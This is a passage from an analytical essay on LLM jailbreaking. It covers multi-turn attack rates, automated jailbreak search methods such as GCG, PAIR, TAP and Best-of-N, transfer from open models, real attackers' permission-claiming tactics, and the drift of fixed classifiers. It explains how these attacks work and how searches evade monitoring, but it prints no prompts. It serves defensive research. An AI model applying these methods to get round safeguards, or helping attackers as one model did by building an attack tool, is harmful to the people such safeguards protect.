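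The 88% almost certainly comes from a different test. The article refers to 15 models from five companies, with success rates from 8% to 88%. Those details match *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a Cisco report from May on harmful requests in general, such as hate speech, violence and attempts to extract hidden instructions. The report does not measure how often chatbots help with biological weapons.

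Conley and Chang sent each model 2,006 single prompts, and made 6,986 multi-turn attacks across all 15 models in 1,456 conversations. The attackers adapted as they went, using strategies such as role-play, rewording refused requests and Crescendo. These are the results for seven of the models, rounded to the nearest percent:

| Model | Single-turn success rate | Multi-turn success rate |
|---|---|---|
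| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34% | 88% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 73% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24% | 43% |
| Nova Lite | 64% | 29% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34% | 8% |

The 88% rate comes from one model in one setting. The median multi-turn rate was 16%, and only two of the 15 models were above 50%. Turning on reasoning for Grok roughly halved its rate, so a change to a model can also make it safer.

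Single-turn scores predicted multi-turn scores poorly. The attack success rate rose ninefold for GPT-5.4 in the multi-turn test but fell sharply for Amazon's three Nova models. The two tests used different attacks, so these changes do not isolate the effect of extra turns. Average success rates for the five main strategies ranged from 20% for Crescendo to 30% for role-play.

Conley and Chang tested the models without the content filters and system prompts of finished products, so the rates are weak evidence of how well safety classifiers would have done. Each result was either a success or a failure, and the report does not specify how much of the scoring was automated. The rates are also per attack, and conversations averaged nearly five attacks, so the share of conversations with at least one success could be higher. An earlier Cisco study of eight open-weight models, which anyone can download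 and run, found a similarly wide range of multi-turn success rates, from about 26% to 93%, according to Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco*.

### Classifiers that read the whole conversation

The obvious response is to give the classifier the whole conversation. With the full history, it can identify what an innocent-looking last message refers to and detect a steady move toward a dangerous subject. Anthropic's exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and answer together, is a step in this direction.

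A classifier that rereads a 20-turn conversation from the start after every turn processes about ten times as much text as one that reads each turn once. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) describes a detector that avoids most of this extra processing by encoding each turn separately and then running a lighter model over the results. The detector outperformed a broad set of alternatives, including Claude Opus 4.7, on conversations unlike those in its training data.

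False alarms are a bigger problem in long conversations because a classifier has more chances to make a mistake. If each turn's check had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, about 2% of harmless 20-turn conversations would set one off. *MultiTurnPSB* (2026) tested an input classifier on simulated medical chats. The classifier cut harmful outcomes by 52.2 percentage points, but it flagged between 16% and 45% of harmless questions, which is too many for any medical service to use it that way.

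More context can even make detection worse. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) tested a detector based on gradients, the signals that developers use to adjust a model during training, on stretches of conversation of different lengths. With artificial harmless chats for comparison, the detector ranked a human-written attack above a harmless chat about 98% of the time. With realistic harmless chats, it separated the two best when it looked at one turn at a time, and it did worse on longer stretches. The paper tested only one type of detector, but the result is a good reason to test conversation-level classifiers on real traffic before trusting them.

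*Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) offers a way to set the threshold. Its system updates a score after every turn and ends the conversation if the score crosses the threshold. The operator collects attack conversations, labels the turn at which each becomes unsafe, and chooses the least strict threshold that stops enough of them in time. With 200 conversations and a 95% target, the threshold would have to stop 191. The method then guarantees that, on average, at least 95% of new attacks will be stopped before the user sees an unsafe answer.

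The guarantee does not limit false alarms, and it holds only if new attacks come from the same mix as the ones the operator collected. When attackers change their methods, the operator has to collect new conversations and set the threshold again.

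## Automated search for jailbreaks

Since 2023, researchers have published programs that search for jailbreaks automatically, so attackers do not have to invent every new one by hand. Some of these programs find a jailbreak in under a minute.

Most of these programs change a prompt, score the target model's response, keep the change if the score improves, and repeat. The people who rewrote the DAN prompt on Reddit did much the same thing, but more slowly, and they could judge a prompt only by reading the reply. The programs differ mainly in how they score a prompt, which determines how much access they need and how many queries they send.

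### Searching with a copy of the model

In July 2023, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, described Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which adds a string of tokens to a harmful request and keeps editing the string. Nearly every early attempt gets a refusal, so "refused" or "answered" is too crude a score to guide the edits. GCG uses a finer one:

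L = −log P(compliant opening | request + string)

The program searches for prompt edits that lower L = −ln P, where P is the probability that the model starts its answer by agreeing to help. If an edit raises P from one in a million to one in a thousand, L falls from 13.8 to 6.9. A user would almost certainly get a refusal either way, but the drop in L measures the program's progress.

Testing every possible edit would take too long, so GCG uses gradients to shortlist promising ones, tests a sample of those, and keeps the best. Computing gradients requires the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), so GCG can search directly only on open models. The resulting string can be a universal jailbreak. Zou and colleagues optimized one string on 25 harmful requests and tested it on 100 new ones. It worked on 98% of the new requests with Vicuna, a small open model, and on 84% with Llama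 2.

GCG's strings look like gibberish, but *AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) produced readable prompts with a genetic algorithm, a search method modeled on natural selection. AutoDAN starts with a handwritten DAN-style prompt and has a language model reword it into a varied population. It keeps the prompts with the best scores, swaps sentences between them, and rewords them again. It scores prompts in a similar way to GCG, so it also needs an open model, though it does not need gradients. It succeeded on 60.8% of requests to Llama 2, compared with 45.4% for GCG and 2.3% for the original handwritten prompt.

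DAN, the prompt Reddit users wrote by hand, was still useful as a starting point for the search. A simpler version of the program succeeded 41.5% of the time when it started from DAN, compared with 27.3% when it started from a plain instruction.

### A language model as the attacker

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR, a method that removed the need for a copy of the target model. One language model writes a jailbreak and the target responds. If a judge decides that the attempt failed, the attacker model receives the response and the score, then writes a new version. PAIR works on closed models because it needs only the text of their replies.

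PAIR is also much faster and cheaper than GCG. On Vicuna, it averaged 34 seconds and less than three cents per request, while GCG took nearly two hours on specialized hardware. With a limit of 90 queries per request, PAIR succeeded on 48% of requests to GPT-4 and 73% of requests to Gemini Pro.

PAIR's successful jailbreaks of GPT-4 took about 24 queries each on average, but failed attempts used all 90. Counting the failures, PAIR used about 121 queries per success on GPT-4 and about 2,200 on Llama 2, where only 4% of requests succeeded. Safety training did not stop the attack on Llama 2, but it raised the number of queries per success to about 18 times that on GPT-4. PAIR did no better against Claude, with success rates of 3% on an early version and zero on Claude 2.1.

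Two months later, *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra et al., 2023) introduced TAP, which improved on PAIR. The attacker model writes several variants in each round, and an evaluator model discards the weak ones before the program sends the rest to the target. TAP succeeded on 90% of requests to GPT-4 with about 29 queries each, compared with 60% and 38 queries for PAIR. Writing several variants mattered most for success. With only one per round, the success rate on GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48%. Without the discarding step, TAP needed nearly twice as many queries.

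### Repeated sampling

Best-of-N is simpler still, because it does not learn from its failures. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) randomly changed how a request was typed and sent new versions until one got a harmful answer. With up to 10,000 versions, they succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o and 78% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With 100 versions, the rates were 50% and 41%, at an estimated cost of $9 for the attack on GPT-4o. They counted partial answers as successes, so some of these jailbreaks would have had limited use.

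They fitted the results with a power law:

−log(success rate) = a × N^(−b)

N is the number of versions tried, a sets the starting level, and b sets how quickly more attempts help. The two figures for Claude imply a b of about 0.28, so each tenfold increase in attempts cuts the left side of the equation roughly in half. Going from 10,000 attempts to 100,000 would raise the success rate only from 78% to about 88%.

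The rate climbs slowly because some requests are much harder to jailbreak than others. If every request had the same chance of success on each attempt, a method that reached 41% after 100 attempts would pass 99% after 1,000.

The formula's reliability is unclear. Hughes and colleagues used the first 1,000 attempts to predict the text results at 10,000, and were off by only 4.4 percentage points on average. But *Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds that success does not follow a clean power law, and suggests that small test sets cause an apparent speed-up at very large N. My figure for 100,000 attempts is therefore only a rough guide.

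When Hughes and colleagues sent a successful prompt again, it worked only about 20% of the time. Posting such a prompt online is therefore of little use, but anyone can share the program that found it.

### Original and current success rates

Xin and colleagues retested three of these methods in 2026. The table shows their results without safety filters:

| Method | Access needed | Search effort per request | Original success rate | 2026 retest |
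|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Model weights | About 256,000 queries | 56% on Llama 2 | Not tested |
| AutoDAN | Model's probabilities | About 12 minutes on one processor | 61% on Llama 2 | 17% on Llama 2 |
| PAIR | Text replies | Up to 90 queries | 48% on GPT-4 | 56% on GPT-4 Turbo |
| TAP | Text replies | Often under 30 queries | 94% on GPT-4o | 41% on GPT-4o |
| Best-of-N | Text replies | Up to 10,000 queries | 89% on GPT-4o | Not tested |

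These differences do not measure how the attacks aged. Llama 2 did not change between the two AutoDAN tests, so the drop from 61% to 17% must come from how the researchers ran and scored the tests. GCG's results on the same model vary even more: Zou and colleagues reported 56%, Liu and colleagues 45%, and Chao and colleagues 2%. Liu and colleagues removed Llama 2's default system prompt, while Chao and colleagues kept it and used Llama Guard as the judge. Llama Guard missed 47% of the jailbroken answers that human reviewers identified.

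Success also depends heavily on the target model. In the retest, AutoDAN succeeded on 6% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B, but on 86% to Qwen2.5 7B and 98% to Mistral 7B, all of which came out after the attack. An old attack can evidently keep working on new models if their developers have not trained against it. The most recent target was a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the retest does not measure how well these methods would work against the frontier models of late 2026.

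### Transfer

An attacker who can't get a closed model's weights can search for a jailbreak on an open model and try it on the closed one. Researchers call this transfer. Zou and colleagues optimized GCG strings on Vicuna and Guanaco, another small open model, and tried up to four strings on each of 388 new requests. At least one string worked on 86.6% of requests to GPT-3.5, 46.9% to GPT-4, and 2.1% to Claude 2. Without an attack, GPT-3.5 complied with 1.8% of the requests, GPT-4 with 8.0%, and Claude 2 with none.

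Transfer attacks prevent the defender from observing the search. When someone runs PAIR or Best-of-N on a commercial model, the operator receives every failed attempt and can block the account or train a classifier on the failures. In a transfer attack, the search runs on the attacker's computer, so the operator doesn't see the failures and can't slow the search with query limits. The operator receives only a handful of finished prompts, and the first one may already work.

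Models probably share weaknesses because developers train them on similar data. Vicuna's developers trained it on ChatGPT's answers, which Zou and colleagues suggest may explain why their strings worked so well on OpenAI's models. Readable prompts also seem to transfer better than gibberish. When Liu and colleagues tested prompts made for Vicuna on Guanaco, AutoDAN's worked 70.6% of the time and GCG's 11.9%. They suspect that GCG fits its strings too closely to one model.

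Zou and colleagues also found signs of this overfitting. Success on closed models rose during the first half of the search and then fell, even though the score on the open models did not get worse. An attacker therefore can't tell from the open model alone when to stop, and may need a few test queries on the real target. Transferred prompts also rarely worked against the best-defended models of the time. Chao and colleagues found that PAIR and GCG prompts that had succeeded on Vicuna worked on at most 1% of requests to Llama 2 and the two Claude models.

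Some evidence suggests that transfer still works. In CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* (September 2026), Matt Fredrikson, who co-wrote the GCG paper and now runs the security company Gray Swan AI, discussed jailbreaks that had transferred directly from small open models to frontier systems. He may partly have meant GCG itself, so his comments don't establish how often transfer succeeds against current models.

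### Reasoning models and trained attackers

In PAIR and TAP, a program tells the attacker model what to do in each round. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026), in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, left the planning to reasoning models, which work through a problem in a private scratchpad before replying. The four attackers were DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B. Each received one set of instructions and then held ten-turn conversations with nine target models, without human help. The researchers used 70 harmful requests, and three models, two of them also targets, scored the answers from 0 to 5. An answer was supposed to get a 5 only if it gave detailed instructions that a layperson could follow.

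The reported overall success rate of 97.14% means that 68 of the 70 requests got a score of 5 in at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target. Any particular attack was much less likely to work.

At least one attacker got a 5 on 90% of requests to DeepSeek-V3, 61% to GPT-4o and 34% to o4-mini, but on only two of the 70 requests to Claude 4 Sonnet. Among the attackers, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded against at least one target on 90% of requests and Qwen3 on 13%. Qwen3 often revealed its strategy to the target, and sometimes confused its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak.

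Hagendorff and colleagues argue that reasoning was essential, because only four of 900 answers (0.4%) got a 5 when the attacker was DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason before it replies. That figure is not comparable with the 97%, which is a share of requests rather than individual answers. In the main experiment, between 2% and 8% of individual answers got a 5, depending on the type of harm. The attackers that reasoned therefore probably did have an advantage, but a much smaller one than comparing 0.4% with 97% suggests. Reasoning was clearly not sufficient, because DeepSeek-V3 had a higher average harm score than Qwen3, which does reason (0.885 compared with 0.55).

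The attackers were also less independent than the word "autonomous" implies. They failed when told only to jailbreak the target. With fuller instructions they succeeded, but they mostly used the persuasion strategies those instructions suggested. Attaching a fixed safety reminder to every message worked well as a defense, and only five of DeepSeek-R1's 900 messages then got an answer that scored a 5. The researchers did not measure how often the reminder would make the target refuse harmless requests.

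Other researchers train models to attack. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey whose later versions cover work up to 2026, describes "investigator agents" trained by reinforcement learning, which means they practice writing prompts and are rewarded for those that work. Some of these agents jailbroke much larger models despite having only a billion parameters, which is small enough to run on a laptop. Fredrikson also discussed training attackers this way.

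Small trained attackers would be hard for AI companies to control. A company can train its own models to refuse to write jailbreaks, but this doesn't stop someone else from training an attacker. Such refusal training may already have some effect. GPT-3.5 was a worse attacker for PAIR than two smaller open models, and Chao and colleagues attribute this partly to its safety training.

### Does automation shorten the life of defenses?

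Automation has made new jailbreaks much easier to find. I think this makes some defenses go stale faster, but I'm doubtful about others. I'm inferring this from the easier search, because none of these studies followed a deployed defense over time.

The case that automated search makes static defenses go stale is strongest for defenses that block particular wordings. OpenAI's November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 apparently recognized popular jailbreak prompts, but an attacker could use PAIR, an automated search method, to look for a replacement in minutes. Automation may also leave defenders with fewer copies of each prompt to train a classifier on, because each attacker can run a separate search instead of copying a shared jailbreak.

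Within weeks of GCG's publication, researchers proposed filtering prompts by perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a language model. In tests by Chao and colleagues on Vicuna, such a filter cut GCG's success rate from 56% to 3%, but PAIR's only from 88% to 81%. AutoDAN and PAIR both appeared in October 2023, about two months after the first of these filters, which is a short time for a defense to go from nearly complete to badly inadequate. However, the filter still worked against GCG, and people, not the search program, devised the new methods.

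Filters that classify prompts by meaning catch more of the fluent attacks. In tests by Xin and colleagues on GPT-4o, Llama Guard flagged 63% of TAP's prompts and 6% of harmless prompts on similar topics, while o3 flagged 97% and 14%. The false alarm rates would probably be lower on ordinary traffic, because these topics were sensitive. PromptGuard flagged every TAP prompt, but also every harmless prompt in that comparison, so its detection rate means very little. Xin and colleagues also found that an attacker who accounts for a filter can regain much of the lost success by searching longer.

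An automated search is easier to detect when it runs on the defender's own system, because it sends many queries that fail. Suppose a filter flags half of all failed attempts. A 24-query PAIR search would set off about a dozen flags, and a 100-query Best-of-N attack about 50. An operator that reviews accounts would have a good chance of noticing either one. Attackers can respond by searching on an open model or by spreading the queries over many accounts, which is why some defenses link similar queries.

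Automated attackers also tend to reuse old ideas. When Chao and colleagues tried PAIR's three sets of instructions separately on Vicuna, the role-play version alone found 82 jailbreaks, compared with 88 for all three together. AutoDAN starts from the DAN prompt, and Hagendorff and colleagues found flattery or rapport-building in 85% of their attackers' messages. A classifier that recognizes role-play in general could therefore keep working against thousands of automatically generated variations. Human creativity still seems worth paying for, since more than 15,000 people have tried to break AI systems for prize money in Gray Swan's red-teaming arena.

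Defenders can use all of these tools too, as OpenAI did when it ran automated attackers against Astra. Developers have an advantage because they have their own model's weights and can run a gradient search on it directly, while outsiders have to rely on transfer or queries. Chao and colleagues suggest using PAIR to generate training data, and Hughes and colleagues suggest using their power law to estimate the risk from a well-funded attacker without running a full attack.

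The attacker still has the easier job because one working prompt is enough, while the developer has to cover many weaknesses without refusing too many harmless requests. But the gap between 90% for DeepSeek-V3 and 3% for Claude 4 Sonnet, against the same four attackers, suggests the developer's work matters at least as much as how easy the search has become.

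## How fast the mix of attacks changes

A program can find a new jailbreak prompt in minutes, but most of these prompts reuse old ideas, so counting them would exaggerate how quickly attacks change. It is more useful to separate three speeds. New families of jailbreaks have appeared a few times a year at most. Within families, forum users alone posted several new variants a day in 2023. Ordinary users took between a few weeks and several months to take up published techniques.

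### New families

The table below dates six families of jailbreaks. A dash means that a family's first published defense has no clear date. Some of the most recent evidence comes from two studies. *For Research Purpose Only* (He and Li, 2026) reran older attacks on newer models in May 2026, and *Keep going bro, you've got this*, an August 2026 study by Cisco Talos, examined logs recovered from attackers.

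| Family | First public appearance | First published defense | Latest evidence that it works | Months between first and latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play and claimed permission | December 2022 (DAN) | – | August 2026 (Cisco Talos) | 44 |
| Encoded requests | March 2023 (Morse code) | – | August 2026 (Adversa AI) | 41 |
| Search on a copy of the model | July 2023 (GCG) | August 2023 | 2026 (Xin and colleagues) | 30 or more |
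| Search with an attacker model | October 2023 (PAIR) | – | May 2026 (He and Li) | 31 |
| Many-shot prompts | April 2024 | April 2024 | May 2026 (He and Li) | 25 |
| Multi-turn conversations | April 2024 (Crescendo) | – | July 2026 (Cisco's biology test) | 27 |

All six families appeared within 16 months, or about one every three months. Later attacks have mostly extended them. For instance, the encrypted prompts of August 2026 belong to the encoded family. But the slowdown in new families depends on how one defines a family, and Best-of-N's repeated sampling could reasonably count as a seventh.

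New jailbreak methods appear much more often than new families of methods. *GuidedBench* (2025) surveys 37 methods proposed between 2022 and early 2025, roughly one a month, and sorts them into a few categories. That rate is a minimum, since a survey is unlikely to cover every method.

Only two jailbreak families have a clear date for the first published defense, and both defenses came quickly. Researchers proposed perplexity filters about a month after GCG appeared, and Anil and colleagues published some defenses against many-shot jailbreaking along with the attack itself. Both families came from researchers, who tend to publish defenses too, while developers often patch forum jailbreaks without announcing it. OpenAI apparently patched DAN this way by November 2023, eleven months after it appeared.

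Publication dates distort these intervals at both ends. DAN was on Reddit by mid-December 2022, but the earliest example in Shen and colleagues' data is from January 8, 2023. Private sharing causes longer delays. One group of prompts took 142 days to spread to Reddit from Discord, a chat platform with closed communities. People on Discord asked others not to post these prompts publicly, to avoid detection.

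He and Li published in November 2026, six months after their main tests, so using the publication date as the latest date would have made the attacks look six months more durable. The logs that Cisco Talos studied are also older than its report, by an unknown amount. An attack family can also last beyond its latest date, which is only when someone last checked for it.

It is fairly safe to conclude that attack families last for years, because errors of up to half a year matter little for intervals of two to four years. But the gap between an attack and its first defense was a month or less in both cases with clear dates, so with errors that large, the table can't show whether defenders are getting faster.

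### New variants

The collection by Shen and colleagues is still the most detailed record of how people revise jailbreaks. They gathered 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 in 14 places, including Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites. They identified 1,405 of them as jailbreaks, mostly from users' labels. That averages nearly four new jailbreaks a day from these sources alone.

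They then sorted the jailbreaks by similarity of wording into 131 groups, which they call communities. About nine in ten groups contained fewer than nine prompts. On average, each of these small groups came from two accounts, with 42 days between its first and last new posting. The 11 larger groups averaged 24 accounts and 208 days. A prompt could remain online and usable long after the last new posting.

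Shen and colleagues suggest that effective prompts spread and ineffective ones vanish, but their tests only weakly support this. On the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, a sample of prompts from the smaller groups succeeded 64.4% of the time, compared with 68.5% for the larger groups. Part of the difference in circulation time also comes from group size itself, because a group with 40 prompts has more chances to include a very early or very late one.

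Popularity may have shortened how long a prompt worked. On the November version, the success rate fell to 16.2% for the smaller groups and 10.3% for the larger ones. The difference is consistent with OpenAI concentrating on the prompts it saw most often.

Of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks, 79% shared only one. But 28 accounts kept posting for more than 100 days and shared nine prompts each on average. The most active one refined and shared 36 prompts over 250 days, about one a week, and quickly adapted its GPT-3.5 jailbreaks to GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

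Revision often made prompts longer. Jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens, 1.5 times the length of ordinary shared prompts. Their length peaked in June, September and November 2023, when OpenAI released updates to ChatGPT. But Shen and colleagues found no significant relationship between length and success. Jailbreak writers may have kept adding material after each update without knowing which parts worked.

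Real conversations contain even more variety. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) took 16,854 harmful prompts from two public collections of chatbot conversations and used GPT-4 to label every tactic in them, such as adding a disclaimer or disguising the request as humor. This produced 105,438 examples, about six per prompt. Merging tactics with similar definitions left 5,688 distinct ones.

The two collections had little in common. One contained 2,526 distinct tactics and the other 3,903, but only about 740 appeared in both, if the merging worked consistently. Roughly 87% of all the tactics would then appear in only one collection. Training a classifier on one collection would leave out many of the tactics in the other, even if both came from the same period.

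However, the 5,688 tactics are not all separate weaknesses, because the count depends on how similar two definitions must be before they count as one. When researchers read about 200 of the prompts, they listed only 35 tactics. There are about 1.6 million ways to choose six tactics from 35, which helps explain how a few families can produce so many prompts. JailbreakDB, a dataset described in *SoK* (2025), contains 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources. Some of those sources are attack methods rather than users, so the total does not measure how many people use jailbreak prompts.

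### Uptake by ordinary users

In 2023, new jailbreaks usually appeared on Reddit or Discord first and reached prompt-sharing websites an average of 23 days later. The basic DAN group took about a month to spread from one Reddit forum to others and to Discord. From September 2023, websites supplied more than 75% of the new jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues collected. Some users of these sites packaged a jailbreak with a model as a ready-made service, so other people could use it without copying the prompt.

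Many users copy well-known prompts. In *WildChat* (2024), a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, 56 users sent a prompt telling the model to act as a 4chan user a total of 408 times. The most popular prompts also change over time, as Piet and colleagues assumed when they simulated daily jailbreak traffic.

Ordinary users do not seem to be getting more sophisticated. In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) measured features such as vocabulary, predictability and length in about 104,000 conversations, sampled from the 2.2 million they had assembled. Jailbreak attempts were hardly more complex than normal conversations, and the complexity of users' messages stayed about the same over time. Toxic answers fell in June 2023, around the time of an OpenAI model update, and mostly stayed lower.

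Creo and colleagues go too far in taking this as evidence against an arms race. They counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if software rated both the user and the chatbot as toxic, whatever technique the user had tried. Someone could switch from role-play to a multi-turn attack without changing the complexity scores. The trend over time also comes from WildChat alone, where 89% of the user messages flagged by OpenAI's moderation tool were sexual, so it is weak evidence about people looking for help with weapons or hacking.

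Complexity can stay stable while forum jailbreaks grow longer, because the studies cover different people. A few enthusiasts can keep developing longer prompts while most users type something simple or paste in a prompt they found.

### What attackers use now

Criminals may use different techniques from those people are willing to publish in forum posts and papers. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-intelligence group, studied prompt histories and other files that hackers had accidentally exposed online. The files came from machines running AI tools, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini.

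The researchers found that attackers usually claimed to have permission. They said they owned the target, or described the work as a hacking contest or a bug bounty, a program that pays people to report security flaws. Some divided a suspicious project into harmless-looking tasks, and others used personas or standing claims of authorization. The researchers found no sophisticated encoding, and the techniques they did find are mostly old. DAN's successors already included claims of special permission in February 2023.

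The models did not always comply. One refused to run an exploit against a live website without written authorization. Another objected to helping a man who appeared to control nearly 2,000 Android TVs, but only after it had built the basic tool for attacking websites with them. When a model refused to probe an app for weaknesses, one attacker didn't need a better jailbreak, because an uncensored model did the work instead.

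It is hard to tell how typical these cases are. Cisco Talos doesn't give the total size of its sample, describing it only as "a significant corpus". One case has 64 sessions, another has five, a third has two very long ones, and a fourth has no recovered conversation. The sample is also skewed toward careless attackers, since those who use more advanced techniques may be better at hiding their logs.

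Such simple claims worked partly because security professionals make many of the same requests for legitimate reasons. Claiming permission would probably be much less effective for someone who wanted to make a nerve agent.

Other reports of real attacks are consistent with these findings. Google Cloud observed a hacking group it calls UNC2814 telling Gemini to act as a senior security auditor. SecuriTricks' *How attackers are jailbreaking LLMs with CTF framing* (2026) describes several operators who presented their requests as hacking contests or security research. The passwords and session names that the model generated contained traces of this framing, which defenders can look for.

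Some people also buy jailbreaks. Group-IB, a security company, counted 251 requests and listings related to jailbreaks on dark-web forums by the end of the third quarter of 2025, almost twice as many as in all of 2024. If all 251 date from those nine months, the monthly rate was about two and a half times that of 2024. But Group-IB sells services for testing against jailbreaks. The count also combines requests with sales listings, and it does not measure completed sales or distinct techniques. Closer monitoring could account for some of the increase.

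Group-IB also gives a rare example of how quickly a seller responds to defenders. A jailbreak template went on sale on a Russian-language forum in October, and public detection rule sets covered it by December. The seller released a second version within weeks. Subscriptions to such kits cost $50 to $200 a month, so a buyer can get regular updates without understanding how the jailbreaks work. This is only one seller, but the people who wrote DAN and shared it for free went through a similar cycle.

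### Old techniques on new models

He and Li reran PAIR and many-shot jailbreaking as comparisons for a new attack of their own. These are the success rates on 80 requests from HarmBench, a standard test set:

| Model | PAIR (2023) | Many-shot (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 30% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9% | 0% |
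| Kimi-K2.5 | 41% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (later test) | 4% | 0% |

Neither attack became steadily less effective on newer models. Many-shot jailbreaking failed completely on GPT-4o but usually worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a newer model whose developer, Anthropic, had helped discover the attack. On GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's filters blocked the many-shot prompts before they reached the model, so the attack may still work on the model itself.

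PAIR's rates probably overstate the danger. Against GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, PAIR succeeded on 41% of HarmBench's 400 requests, but 100 of those requests were for copyrighted text. Without them, the rate was 27%, which implies about 83% on the copyright requests alone. On a different set of 50 harmful requests, PAIR never exceeded 6% on the GPT, Gemini and Claude models tested in May. However, He and Li gave PAIR a fairly small search budget in these tests, so an attacker who searched longer might do better.

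Old techniques are more dangerous when combined. In July 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues tested combinations of 67 techniques for the research organization FAR.AI (*AI Security Leaderboard*). Most of the techniques came from papers, code repositories and online communities. The researchers generated 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500. They called a combination universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five areas covering weapons and cyberattacks.

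Sixty-three of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, and 18 were universal jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The combinations chosen by the red-teamer did far better, with 385 for Grok and 231 for Gemini. None of the 1,500 combinations was a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but the tests were static, so this is not evidence that either model resists adaptive attacks.

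Timm and colleagues rewrote the public techniques instead of copying them because they expected developers to have patched the exact prompts. They did not test the originals, but their assumption fits the behavior of GPT-3.5 in November 2023, when small changes in wording made some blocked prompts work again.

A model update can also fix one area and leave others exposed. The red-teamer's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more.

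Particular prompts often stop working, but the techniques behind them usually persist and return in new combinations. A technique can still become nearly useless against a well-defended model, as PAIR did against GPT-5.6 Sol, but this is due to the model's defenses, not the technique's age. The most likely change for a classifier from one month to the next is therefore an old technique in unfamiliar wording or an unfamiliar combination. A completely new family is much rarer but harder to prepare for, because the classifier has no earlier examples to learn from.

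## How a fixed classifier loses accuracy as attacks drift

A classifier that nobody updates loses much less accuracy to old techniques in new wording than to unfamiliar kinds of attack. In the most direct test so far, Piet and colleagues found that a fixed detector's detection rate fell by about five percentage points over nine months of gradual drift. Even a regularly retrained detector missed nearly nine out of ten attacks when they tested it on two kinds that were missing from their data.

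### The JailbreaksOverTime data

Researchers need dated attacks to measure drift, but AI companies rarely publish what their users type. Piet and colleagues instead built a dataset from public sources, with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. The harmless prompts are real ones from WildChat. About 900 of the jailbreaks come from forum posts that Shen and colleagues collected. That collection had 2,674 distinct prompts labeled as jailbreaks, but Piet and colleagues discarded about two thirds of them, mostly because they were role-play scenarios written for one purpose or were not jailbreaks at all.

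The other 3,000 jailbreaks simulate daily use. They come from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on them. The researchers used 188 archived copies of the site to estimate each jailbreak's net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) on every day, then drew ten jailbreaks a day. Each draw was equally likely to represent a novice or an experienced user. Novices choose a jailbreak with a probability proportional to its net votes, while experienced users choose in proportion to how fast its votes are rising. For example, if the choice is between a jailbreak with 300 net votes that gained 2 today and one with 100 that gained 8, a novice would pick the first 75% of the time, and an experienced user would pick the second 80% of the time.

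The researchers added a different harmful question to each jailbreak that lacked one, so that a detector could not succeed by memorizing the questions.

This is a reasonable way to work around missing data, but the 3,000 draws come from only 76 distinct jailbreaks, so each appears about 40 times on average. A detector that learned a popular jailbreak in the first month kept getting credit whenever it came up again. Vote totals also tend to build up, so the simulated novices favor older prompts. Both features probably make drift look slower than it was. Treating each jailbreak as new on the day its votes peaked has the opposite effect, since one posted in February that went viral in June counts as a June jailbreak.

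### Nine months without an update

Piet and colleagues trained a detector built from Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta, on the first month of data and then left it unchanged. Its miss rate, averaged over 28-day windows, rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. Its scores for the hardest jailbreaks declined gradually, so the researchers describe the drift as slow.

At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the fixed detector caught 95.8% of jailbreaks over the whole period, while a version retrained every week caught 99.7%. In the last month, the fixed detector caught 94.5% and the retrained version still caught 99.7%. Raising the false alarm rate to 1% would have reduced the share of jailbreaks the fixed detector missed that month from 5.5% to 2.5%.

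The fixed detector evidently missed later jailbreaks because it hadn't been trained on them, not because they were harder to recognize, since the retrained detector caught nearly all of them. Results for a smaller model, TinyLlama, support this. At a 1% false alarm rate, a fixed TinyLlama detector missed 6.5% of jailbreaks over the period, and the fixed Llama detector missed 2.0%. When the researchers retrained both every week with correct labels, the miss rates were 0.3% and 0.2%. TinyLlama could learn the new jailbreaks almost as well as Llama, but it generalized less well from the old ones. An operator who chooses a small classifier to save computing power may therefore have to update it more often.

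Of the jailbreaks that the retrained detector missed, 43% did not get a harmful answer from the model the researchers used.

### Half-life and doubling time

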